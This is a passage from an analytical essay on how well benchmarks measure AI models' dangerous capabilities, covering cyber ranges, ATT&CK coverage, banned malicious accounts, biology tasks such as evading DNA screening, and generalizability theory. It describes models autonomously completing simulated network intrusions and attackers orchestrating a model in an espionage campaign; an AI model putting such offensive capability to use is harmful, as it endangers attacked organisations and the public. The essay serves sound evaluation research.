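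*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, by Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) of Cisco, makes the broader objection that benchmarks provide only part of a risk assessment. Risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and provides part of the evidence about frequency. Attackers' willingness to adopt AI also depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more targets, requires little expertise and helps them avoid defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many more people it enables to attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda name 3CB among the benchmarks whose authors treat success at a task as direct evidence of risk.

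Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Several studies had found that language models write convincing phishing emails, and ChatGPT made such a model widely available in late 2022. But the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. Another organisation's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the organisation attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domains. If losing free domains reduced phishing more than language models increased it, writing was probably not what limited phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite an argument that scammers deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case a test of fluent writing would measure the wrong skill.

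The phishing figures are old, and the authors acknowledged that adoption might simply be slow. Their own test of AI assistants also shows how easily a designer can miss an important stage. When they mapped its 100 prompts to ATT&CK, they found none for initial access, resource development or lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others). Anyone who had checked the prompts against the list of tactics beforehand would have noticed the gaps.

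### Results on cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a person or an AI model can carry out a whole attack. Success on a range is the kind of outcome needed for Messick's external aspect, and it is much closer to real harm than capturing a flag in a separate challenge.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the models.

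In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the company attack, called The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, success rates of 60% and 30% on the whole attack would require success rates of about 98.4% and 96.3% on each step.

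Both models were already close to perfect on AISI's separate tasks. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them under a limited budget and for the sixth once AISI lifted the limit. The ranges could still measure how much room either model had to improve, which the separate tasks no longer could, but they did not clearly establish which model was better. With ten attempts each, two equally good models that completed nine runs between them would differ by three or more completed runs about 37% of the time.

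A comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download, provides better evidence that separate tasks and whole attacks can rank models differently. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 separate tasks, but on the range The Last Ones it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the task results because it has few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a long operation.

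*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* reported a similar gap in 2025. Models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but had only 20–40% success in multi-step contests against opponents. The contests differ from the knowledge tests in format and difficulty as well as length, so the drop does not measure the effect of chaining alone.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, on separate tasks, on multi-stage scenarios and on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) adds results from the institute's hardest range.

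| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage scenarios) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber (real systems) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Zero Energy (whole network) | No successful runs | All 11 completed runs |

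The results on the separate tasks alone would have shown a modest improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that on Zero Energy, the older model never succeeded and the newer one succeeded in every run except a twelfth, which an infrastructure problem stopped. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

Greater reliability at each stage could explain part of this jump, since small improvements multiply along a chain. But the newer models also worked differently on Zero Energy, which simulates the well-defended network of a fictional research company. AISI planted no attack route in it. Zorz (2026) describes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* how the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, and a checklist of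 known techniques has no obvious place for it.

Attempts are also cheap. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, an attacker could make a hundred attempts for about $17,000.

Zorz reports several reservations about the results from AISI's technical report. The institute turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but nobody to respond to an intrusion. The models had to obtain an administrator's credential, which is a narrow goal. The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. A mistake in the range's router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, a stage AISI had meant to include. Whole-attack tests can have shortcuts too, so someone still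 has to check the logs for them.

AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which requires a different kind of study. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that AISI commissioned, in which 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half had access to AI tools. Researchers can compare people at different skill levels to learn whose obstacles a model removes, which they cannot learn from a range with no human attacker.

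### What 832 banned accounts show about breadth

Anthropic has studied how real attackers use its models. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account holder had done and mapped the activity to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques and sub-techniques. (The count includes a few entries from the list for mobile devices and comes from version 18, so it is not a share of the totals for 3CB's edition.)

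The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds ratings of the person's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm they wanted to do, and the actual or potential impact. A traditional formula would multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them would make the risk zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they did not want to overlook someone who had built working malware but had no known victims yet. The drawback is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

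Accounts that used more techniques had only somewhat higher risk scores. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounted for about 7% of the variation in risk. It should have been much higher if a broad range of techniques made an attacker dangerous. The median account holder used 16 techniques. Technical skill was also a weak guide, and its correlation with the other parts of the score was 0.28.

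The kind of technique mattered more. Most people used the models to prepare attacks, and 69% used them to develop capabilities such as malware. Only 54 of the 832 used them for lateral movement. Those 54 scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and the team found no stronger marker of a high-risk account. Techniques such as remote access and credential theft were also three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. Hiding malicious code and sending targeted phishing emails were common at every level of risk.

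One case is especially hard to reconcile with the coverage argument. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100. It had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That was above the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. The group stood out because of the software it had built around Claude, which let the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and choose its next steps autonomously.

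All 13,873 observations fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but the taxonomy has no entry for this kind of autonomous orchestration, which Anthropic considers the most dangerous behaviour. A test could therefore have an item for every entry in ATT&CK and still omit orchestration. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing tactics, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. But an extra category with one item would not solve the problem if that item tested orchestration in only one setting.

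The study has serious limits as evidence about tests of AI models. The accounts are not a random sample of attackers, or even of banned accounts, because the team chose those with enough detail to map. People who hid their purpose well may be missing. Everyone in the sample was already using AI for malicious cyber activity, which probably narrows the range of risk and weakens correlations with it.

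The company also built the score, so its findings about risk partly reflect its own views of what is risky. Anthropic says lateral movement is among the activities given the highest risk weight in its scoring. If lateral movement directly raises the score, the finding that it goes with high scores is partly circular. The team removed technical skill from the score before correlating the two, but reported no similar check for lateral movement. A stronger study would use an outcome outside the score, such as whether the attacker got into the intended network.

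Most importantly, the number of techniques a person uses is different from the number a model can perform. These people all had access to models from one company, so they differed mostly in their goals and methods, and a skilled thief may need only five techniques. The low correlation is good evidence that counting techniques is a poor way to identify dangerous users, but a model capable of 400 techniques may still be more dangerous than one capable of 40. The espionage case is more informative on that point because it shows that linking techniques together can matter more than adding new ones.

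### From biology benchmarks to the laboratory

Biological threats also involve a series of steps, and a model that does well on a computer-based test may be little help with physical work. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recommend in *ABC-Bench* that each benchmark task correspond to a step on a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can use the tasks together to estimate a model's chance of completing the whole pathway. Their three tasks cover designing DNA fragments, getting past DNA suppliers' checks on orders, and programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. They acknowledge that these leave out other steps.

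The team compared eight models with biologists who had doctorates or similar experience. The biologists spent 175 hours on the three tasks and averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. Every model scored higher than the median biologist on all three, although some refused so many requests that their results are uncertain. Several models had perfect scores on individual tasks.

To check the robot task on a real robot, Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit and photographs of the robot's work surface. A human assistant ran the model's code and passed any error messages back to it. The team did this three times, and sequencing confirmed that the robot had assembled the DNA correctly each time.

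The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because it did not always check its work with the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it kept receiving error messages until the code ran. For this step, the benchmark underestimated what the model could do with a little help. But three successes are not many, since a procedure that worked only 37% of the time would still produce three in a row about 5% of the time.

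The experiment also provides little evidence about novices. The researchers chose the procedure and supplied the kit, and a robot measured and moved the liquids. Someone working alone might contaminate a sample or fail to notice that a step had gone wrong, and the benchmark has no task for either problem. To find out whether benchmark scores predict what novices achieve, researchers would have to assign novices at random to work with or without AI and compare their laboratory results. They would also need to test several models with different scores, because a trial of one model can show whether that model helps but not whether a higher score means more help.

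GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every request in the task about suppliers' checks, while refusals in the robot task were rare. If a step in an attack is necessary, a model's refusal to help with it stops anyone who relies on that model alone, however good the model is at the other steps. But other models in the study seldom refused, and a person can use different models for different steps. Developers who test only their own model on a complete pathway may therefore underestimate what someone could do with several models.

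### The routes that a range leaves out

Defenders of coverage can fairly reply that a range also underrepresents the domain, because it follows one route through one network, or at most a few. The 12 successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra give a fairly precise idea of how it does on Zero Energy, but because they all attempt the same item, they do not show whether it could attack a company that keeps everything in the cloud, deceive an employee or damage a factory. An evaluator who uses 14 separate challenges instead of a single range covers more of the domain but has much weaker evidence about each part.

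The choice of targets can change an evaluation's conclusion. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI found that the same model could break into a more secure network every time. These findings are compatible, because "hardened" covers many levels of defence and Irregular's targets included individual pieces of software and hardware. But OpenAI's critical threshold also refers to hardened targets, so a company's choice of test targets could determine whether its model appears to reach that threshold.

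Failed runs can also hide a model's later-stage skills. A model that stalls at step 10 of The Last Ones provides no evidence about the remaining 22 steps, and it might be excellent at them. That matters if a human attacker could get it past the obstacle. Evaluators could start some runs with the earlier steps already complete, or test the later skills separately. Either approach restores some of the coverage that a single run from the beginning lacks.

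The evasion results give another reason to keep separate tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at only about half of Irregular's evasion tasks and was no better at them than GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakness mattered little on Zero Energy, which had automated protection but nobody looking for intruders. On a network with an alert security team, it might have determined whether the attack succeeded. Evaluators needed the separate tasks to find this weakness and the range to find that the model could take over a network. Irregular's three levels of testing allow for both. A taxonomy is still useful, because evaluators can record which techniques a model used on each range and build the next range around those it has not yet had to use.

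## How well one item stands for its category

Irregular had a group of evasion tasks, so it could report that GPT-6 Astra solved about half of them. A single evasion task would have produced only a pass or a failure, with no way to tell whether the result was typical. The risk of being misled by one item depends on how much a model's results vary among the items that could represent the same category. Psychologists have measured such variation in schoolchildren, soldiers and medical students, and a few researchers have begun to measure it in AI models.

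### Coverage at each level

The 15 items in *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* can cover all the tactics in the edition of ATT&CK it uses, but at most 7.4% of the techniques and at most 2.4% of the techniques and sub-techniques combined.

The 3CB paper claims that solving a challenge accurately reflects a model's ability to apply the technique the challenge describes. That may well be right, but a claim about the whole tactic is much broader, because a tactic contains dozens of techniques and sub-techniques, many of which have little in common.

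Moving down a level of the taxonomy does not solve the problem. A test with 637 items would cover every entry in the list with one item each, but attackers can carry out most sub-techniques in many ways. Whether one item is enough depends on how varied the category is. It may be plenty for a sub-technique that everyone carries out in the same way, but far too few for a tactic like evasion.

### What a run of failures rules out

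Suppose an evaluator could draw items at random from everything that belongs in a category. Let p be the share of those items that the model can solve. The model then fails n random items in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the model's success rate in the category:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this upper bound, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all n items. The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the true rate for a model that passes every item.

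| Random items in the category | Upper bound if the model fails them all | Lower bound if it passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 90.5% |

A model's result on one item, pass or fail, rules out almost no values for its pass rate across the category. To get the upper bound on that rate below 5% with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need 59 items, and the model would have to fail all of them.

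Even a test with fairly many items per category can leave a model's success rate in that category very uncertain. In Google DeepMind's trial of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model seems to have solved 1 of 9 reconnaissance challenges. If those nine were a random sample of reconnaissance challenges, the upper bound on its success rate would be 43%.

Results from all the categories together are more informative than the result from any one category. If a model fails one random item in each of 14 equally weighted categories, the 95% upper confidence bound on its average success rate is 19%. This bound holds even if the model is better at some categories than others, because for a given average, uneven rates make 14 straight failures less likely. But a low average doesn't rule out a strong skill in one category. A model that could solve 94% of lateral movement items and nothing else would still fail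 all 14 items 6% of the time.

Testing one item per tactic can also make a model look weak where it isn't. A model that can solve 90% of the items in every tactic will fail at least one of 14 items, one from each tactic, about 77% of the time. An evaluator who reads the results by tactic will then report that the model is bad at, say, persistence, when the test happened to use one of the few persistence items it can't solve.

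### Why ten attempts are not ten items

3CB runs each model on each challenge at least ten times, which might seem to make up for having so few challenges. It does so only in part. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the variance of an average benchmark score, where n is the number of items and k is the number of attempts at each:

variance = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

Here μ is the model's average success rate over all possible items, and σ² measures how much its success rate varies between items. More attempts reduce the first term, which comes from chance variation between attempts at the same item, but not the second, which comes from chance in the choice of items.

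Suppose a model's average success rate in a category is 50%, and the variance of its success rates across items, σ², is 0.15. One attempt at one item estimates that average with a variance of 0.25. Ten attempts at the same item reduce the variance to 0.16, and a million would reduce it only to about 0.15. One attempt at each of ten items reduces it to 0.025. The standard deviation of the estimate therefore falls from 50 percentage points to 40 with ten attempts at one item, and to 16 with one attempt at each of ten items.

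An evaluator can learn more about the item itself from repeated attempts. If a model fails ten independent attempts, its chance of success on any single attempt at that item is probably below 26%, by the same upper-bound formula. The upper bound for the category is still 95%.

The ten attempts may not be independent. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models graded the same answers several times. At first, 99.8% of the repeated gradings were exact copies of earlier ones, because the software relaying the requests had stored the responses and returned them again. This made the graders look almost perfectly consistent.

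Published error margins often don't account for the choice of test items. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), current practice at best reports confidence intervals that reflect repeated runs at the same settings and ignore differences between items, with the exceptions of AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, which do account for the sampling of items. An interval that ignores these differences can be very narrow even for a test with 14 items. It shows how the score would change if the evaluator ran the same 14 items again, which is seldom what a developer needs to know before a release.

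### Generalizability theory

Psychologists have a general method for such problems called generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book. They treated a score as one sample from a universe of observations that the tester would have accepted just as readily, using other items or graders, or made on another day. The method estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from items, graders and days, and how well a test of a given length would represent the universe.

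In education, the aim is usually to measure people. Anand puts AI systems in their place. The full formula has terms for the graders, but these drop out when a program checks for a flag. With repeated attempts averaged out as well, the generalizability coefficient is

G = M / (M + I/n)

M is the variance between models in general ability, n is the number of items, and I is the variance of the interaction between models and items. An interaction occurs when a model does better or worse on an item than expected from its general ability and the item's difficulty. For example, GPT-4o solved a 3CB challenge that the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed. A coefficient of 1 means that the test ranks models exactly as the whole universe of items would. Test designers often treat 0.80 as the minimum for a usable score.

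Suppose M is 1 and I is 4. With fifteen items, G is 1/(1 + 4/15), or 0.79, so the total is close to the usual standard. With one item, G is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. The same fifteen results rank models fairly well overall but very poorly within any one category.

On these figures, a test needs 16 items for its total score to reach 0.80. If each of 14 categories must reach 0.80 on its own items, the test needs 16 per category, or 224 in all. For comparison, AISI used 70 separate tasks when it compared open-weight models with leading ones.

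The coefficient applies to rankings, but many decisions depend on a model's absolute score. 3CB's leaderboard labels a model high risk if it has solved 13 challenges, regardless of how other models do. If the designers wrote hard challenges, every model would solve fewer of them, and this would not show in the ranking. For absolute decisions, variance in item difficulty therefore also counts as error. If that variance is 2, the coefficient for fifteen items falls from 0.79 to 1/(1 + 6/15), or 0.71.

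### A weak category or an unlucky item

The figure of 0.20 holds only if the category itself makes no difference. Suppose instead that some models are better at lateral movement as a whole than their general ability suggests. Part of the interaction, C, then belongs to the category, and the rest belongs to the particular item. The coefficient for how well one item represents its category becomes (M + C)/(M + I).

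| Variance belonging to the category (C) | Variance belonging to the item | How well one item represents its category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

With one item per category, all three rows lead to the same pattern of scores. A model that fails the lateral movement item may be bad at lateral movement or just bad at that item, and the evaluator can't tell which from the scores, no matter how many models they test.

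How to read the results depends on which row is true. If C is 0, categories don't matter, and a model's total score is a much better guide to its lateral movement skills than the lateral movement item is. If C is 4, the lateral movement item is an excellent guide, and the evaluator should take its result seriously even when it conflicts with the total.

A second item in each category would separate the effect of the category from the effect of the individual item. If categories matter, results on two lateral movement items should agree more closely across models than results on one lateral movement item and one persistence item. The extra agreement estimates C, although a good estimate requires results from many models.

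Survey statisticians face the same difficulty. If they divide a population into groups, called strata, draw one unit at random from each and weight it by the stratum's size, their estimate of the population total is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many such surveys. But they cannot get an unbiased estimate of the variance of that estimate, because estimating the variance within a stratum requires at least two units from it.

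The usual remedy is to pair similar strata and treat each pair as one. Suppose a model solves 80% of the items in one tactic and 20% in another, and the evaluator draws one item from each. The true variance of the number of passes is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32. The paired method estimates this variance by squaring the difference between the two results. The results differ 68% of the time, so the estimate averages 0.68, which is too high by 0.36, the square of the gap between the two success rates.

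A conservative estimate of uncertainty is often good enough in surveys, and AI evaluators can also use one to put an error margin on the total. The standard error that the Inspect version of 3CB reports for GPT-4o is the figure for eleven independent draws from a single pool. If tactics differ a lot in difficulty, that figure probably overstates the uncertainty for a sample spread over them. This approach doesn't work for a single category, because the evaluator has only one result and nothing to compare it with.

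### Schoolchildren and soldiers

The assumption that I is four times M is close to what researchers have found in people. In the early 1990s, several American states were replacing multiple-choice questions with practical tasks, such as testing which paper towel absorbs the most water. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, applied generalizability theory to three sets of results from schools and two from the armed forces. The interaction between people and tasks was the largest source of error in all five.

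| People tested | Share of variation from person-by-task interaction | Coefficient for one task | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, practical science | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Pupils, mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| Pupils, California science assessment | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

The riflemen's tasks included giving CPR, installing a field telephone and setting up a landing zone for helicopters, so success at one unsurprisingly did little to predict success at the others. Their job resembles a broad tactic in ATT&CK, which groups quite different activities under one aim.

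Narrower categories didn't solve the problem. In one science task, pupils used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside six closed boxes. The boxes were very similar, but pupils who succeeded with some still failed with others. Shavelson and colleagues also warned against making tasks more alike to raise the coefficient, because the tasks might no longer reflect the variety of the subject.

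Disagreement between graders contributed little to the error, and one trained grader was enough. 3CB removes this disagreement by having a program check for the flag, but it still has the large error that comes from using one item to represent a category.

*Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999) complicates these results by taking up a criticism that Cronbach and three colleagues made in 1997. Pupils usually do each task only once, so researchers can't tell a pupil who is bad at a task from one who did it on a bad day. The 1993 report had some evidence on this from 26 pupils who did two tasks in both May and October. Pupils doing better on one task in May and on the other in October accounted for 59% of the variation. Another 32% came from consistent differences between pupils in which task they did better.

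An AI evaluator can reset a model and run it on the same item as often as necessary, whereas a pupil who repeats a task remembers the first attempt. Ten attempts at each item are therefore very useful for finding out how much of an apparent weakness is due to chance, even though they do not add new items to the sample.

### Doctors and case specificity

Medical educators call the same phenomenon case specificity. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing one kind of clinical exam, explains that success on one problem poorly predicts success on another. Examiners who once questioned a student at length about a single patient have largely moved to exams with many short cases.

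In the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move between stations and meet a different simulated patient or task at each. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, give its reliability as 0.54 after one hour of testing, 0.69 after two, 0.82 after four and 0.90 after eight. They caution that the figures for each type of exam come from a single study, and they use them only to show that every method needs a large sample.

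Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth also conclude, more surprisingly, that standardisation matters much less than sampling. Oral exams based on patient cases, which examiners had long considered too subjective, reached a reliability of 0.82 in four hours, the same as the OSCE. The OSCE's creators had expected it to be reliable because every student faced the same conditions, but Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth think it was reliable mainly because short stations allowed more cases. On this evidence, carefully standardised software for running a cyber evaluation would not make up for having one item per tactic, despite its obvious benefits.

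The number of stations an exam needs varies widely. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* describes an exam for surgical trainees that needed 38 four-and-a-half-minute stations to exceed a reliability of 0.80. Another approach used eight stations over four hours. Most OSCEs in the research it reviews had reliability coefficients between 0.5 and 0.6, below the usual standard even for exams that decide people's careers.

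A Canadian study comes closest to measuring C, the variance that belongs to a category. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, analysed three licensing exams taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each exam had about 35 written cases, with one or more questions on each, so the researchers could separate a student's weakness on a case from weakness on a single question about it.

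About 80% of the error was variation among questions within the same case. The interaction between students and questions had an average variance of 0.1106, compared with 0.0195 for the interaction between students and cases. The variance between students in general ability was smaller than either. The coefficient for how well one question represents a student's performance on its case is (M + C)/(M + I), where M is the variance in general ability, C is the student-case interaction, and I is the two interactions combined. With these figures, the coefficient is at most about 0.26.

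Norman and colleagues also calculated the best way to use a fixed amount of exam time, given that a second question about the same patient takes less time than a new case. Of the designs they compared, one question per case had the lowest reliability and two or three had the highest. The gain was small, with reliability ranging from 0.541 to 0.579.

If cyber challenges behaved like these questions, knowing a challenge's tactic would be little help in predicting which models could solve it. The number of challenges would then matter more than how evenly they covered ATT&CK. But these questions are a weak basis for a prediction about AI. Questions on the same case could cover quite different things, such as diagnosis and treatment, whereas a model may be consistently bad at a tactic because its training data contained little about it.

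### Estimates for AI models

The available estimates for AI come from tests of chat, mathematics and programming, not cyber offence or biology. Anand analysed 350,000 gradings of answers to prompts from three chat benchmarks and a fourth set chosen for the study. The answers came from 42 systems (14 models, each with three sets of instructions). On two of the benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, differences between systems in general quality accounted for only 4.1–4.5% of the variation in scores. With 30 prompts and one grader, the coefficients were 0.46 for MT-Bench, 0.54 for AlpacaEval 2 and 0.74 for the third benchmark, Arena-Hard.

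Inconsistent grading causes part of this error, so a test that checks for flags should have less error with the same number of items. Similar models are harder to tell apart, though. When Anand looked only at ten leading models, the share of variation due to general quality was between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets of prompts.

Anand's main result is that adding items cannot raise the coefficient above a certain limit. Some graders favour particular systems, and with a single grader this bias affects every item in the same way. As the number of items grows, the coefficient therefore approaches M/(M + J), where J is the variance of the interaction between systems and graders. For MT-Bench, the limit was 0.60 with all nine graders in the study, one of them deliberately weak, and 0.80 with the six current ones.

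Cyber tests without graders can have the same limit because the command format affects some models more than others. GPT-4o did much better on 3CB when it wrote its commands in XML than in JSON, while some other models hardly changed. Suppose models vary in general ability with a variance of 1, and the interaction between models and command formats has a variance of 0.5. A test that uses only one format then cannot have a coefficient above 1/1.5, or 0.67, even if it has an item for each of the 637 entries in ATT&CK. 3CB partly avoids this by trying several formats and keeping each model's best result.

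*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. Using results for many pairs of models of roughly similar ability, Wang measured separately how much noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question and how much comes from the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, the noise from repeated answers is usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half that due to repeated answers.

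This suggests that AI models differ less from one another than people do in which items are hard for them. Wang thinks this is because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. A company that wants to know whether its new model beats the old one may therefore learn more from running the same items many times than the studies of schoolchildren would suggest.

A single item is much less useful for measuring the absolute level of a model's ability than for comparing two models. In a comparison, an unusually hard item lowers both models' scores, so its effect largely cancels out. There is no such cancellation when an evaluator wants to know how much of a category one model can do. Wang points out that averaging over more answers cannot reduce the noise from the choice of questions, and researchers can ignore this noise only if they care about those exact questions, as in a driving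 test with a published list. The results also come from tests of correct answers in single subjects, and a set of 14 attack tactics is probably more varied than a set of mathematics problems.

Even comparing two models takes more than a handful of items if each model attempts each item only once. Wang's rule of thumb for the standard error of the difference between two models is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the success rate and N is the number of items. With 15 items and a success rate of about one half, this is 13 percentage points. The models would have to differ by about 25 points, or roughly four items, for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. This threshold relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for so small a test.

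Researchers could make similar estimates for dangerous capabilities if evaluators published results for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this should be standard practice, because a total score doesn't show whether results on the items correlate. The accompanying archive, OpenEval, holds 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Cyber evaluators have good reasons to keep some challenges secret, but they could still publish a table listing each item by number, its tactic, and which models passed it. That would be enough to estimate I and, with two items per tactic, C.

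### Whether items are a sample at all

These calculations all assume random sampling, but test designers write their items and almost never draw them at random. The psychologist Jane Loevinger raised this objection in the 1960s. A pollster can in principle list the members of a population and pick some at random, but nobody has a list of every possible test item. In her view, a test does not meet the statistical conditions for being called a sample from a domain.

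In *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, McDonald (2003) defends the idea of a domain of items but suspects that designers usually write their best items first, so later ones differ in quality, belong less clearly to the domain and begin to fall into separate groups. A test with one item per tactic would consist entirely of first ideas. For many tactics, the first idea is likely to be a well-known technique covered heavily in models' training data. If so, passing that item is weaker evidence of ability on the rest of the tactic than passing a randomly chosen item would be.

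McDonald also notes that some domains are too small for the theory. A test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies can have only nine items, and its designer does not need to estimate anything about an infinite number of others. A very narrow sub-technique might be similar. If there are only three ways to carry it out, three items cover it completely.

Cronbach and his coauthors' calculations assume that the items are exchangeable with others of the same kind, so that the tester would have been equally content with a different set. This is a weaker assumption than random drawing, which they did not claim designers use. In 1982, Kane went further and treated validity itself as a matter of sampling. He regarded random sampling as an assumption that researchers should examine and, where possible, test. The universe he sampled from also included different methods of measuring the same thing.

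Shavelson and colleagues used Kane's approach to compare four methods of giving pupils the same two science tasks. The average score out of six was 3.90 on computer simulations and 1.85 on short written questions. Agreement between pairs of methods averaged only 0.42. Notebooks in which pupils recorded their work were the only good substitute for watching them do it. An evaluator who tests a tactic with one terminal challenge has therefore sampled only one method as well as only one item.

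The exchangeability assumption is hard to believe for 3CB, because its expert preferred techniques that were easy to simulate. Choosing items deliberately can be sensible, for instance when an evaluator picks an especially hard item to learn more from a pass, or an especially easy one to learn more from a failure. But the bounds and coefficients for random items don't apply directly to items chosen deliberately.

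According to McDonald, items that all measure one ability don't have to be representative in other respects, and he recommends a coefficient called omega that doesn't require them to be. Researchers can test whether the results are consistent with a single ability, but only for the items they already have. The method therefore works best for uniform categories, where one item was already least likely to mislead.

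For cyber offence, ATT&CK partly resolves Loevinger's objection because it lists attack techniques. Nobody can list all possible challenges, but an evaluator can number the techniques under each tactic, draw some at random and write challenges for those. Some techniques would be difficult or expensive to simulate, and the evaluator could report which ones had to be left out so that readers would know what the sample no longer represents.

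Cronbach proposed a direct test of the remaining assumption in 1971. Two teams separately write tests using the same domain definition and item-writing rules, and the same people take both tests. If the definition and rules are good enough, the two sets of scores should agree apart from sampling error. Two teams of penetration testers could do this with ATT&CK by each writing one challenge per tactic, then testing the same models on both sets.

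The agreement between the two teams' challenges for the same tactic would estimate how well one item represents its category. With M at 1 and I at 4, the agreement would be about 0.20 if tactics make no difference and 0.60 if they account for half of the interaction. The teams should first draw their techniques at random. Otherwise, both might choose the most obvious technique for every tactic, and their results would agree closely without providing evidence about the other techniques.

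## How the choice and weighting of categories change the verdict

Even with a hundred items for every tactic, a test's verdict depends on three choices in its blueprint: which categories it has, how finely it divides them, and how much each counts towards the total. A published taxonomy appears to settle the first two, and many evaluators settle the third by adding up the passes. This also gives each category a weight, and other weights can rank the same models differently.

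### Nine categories for bacterial threats

The Bacterial Biothreat Schema shows how people make these choices in practice. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues built it to organise questions about whether language models could help someone carry out a bacterial attack (*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, 2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the work in *Latest from the FMF* among the AI-biology projects it has supported.

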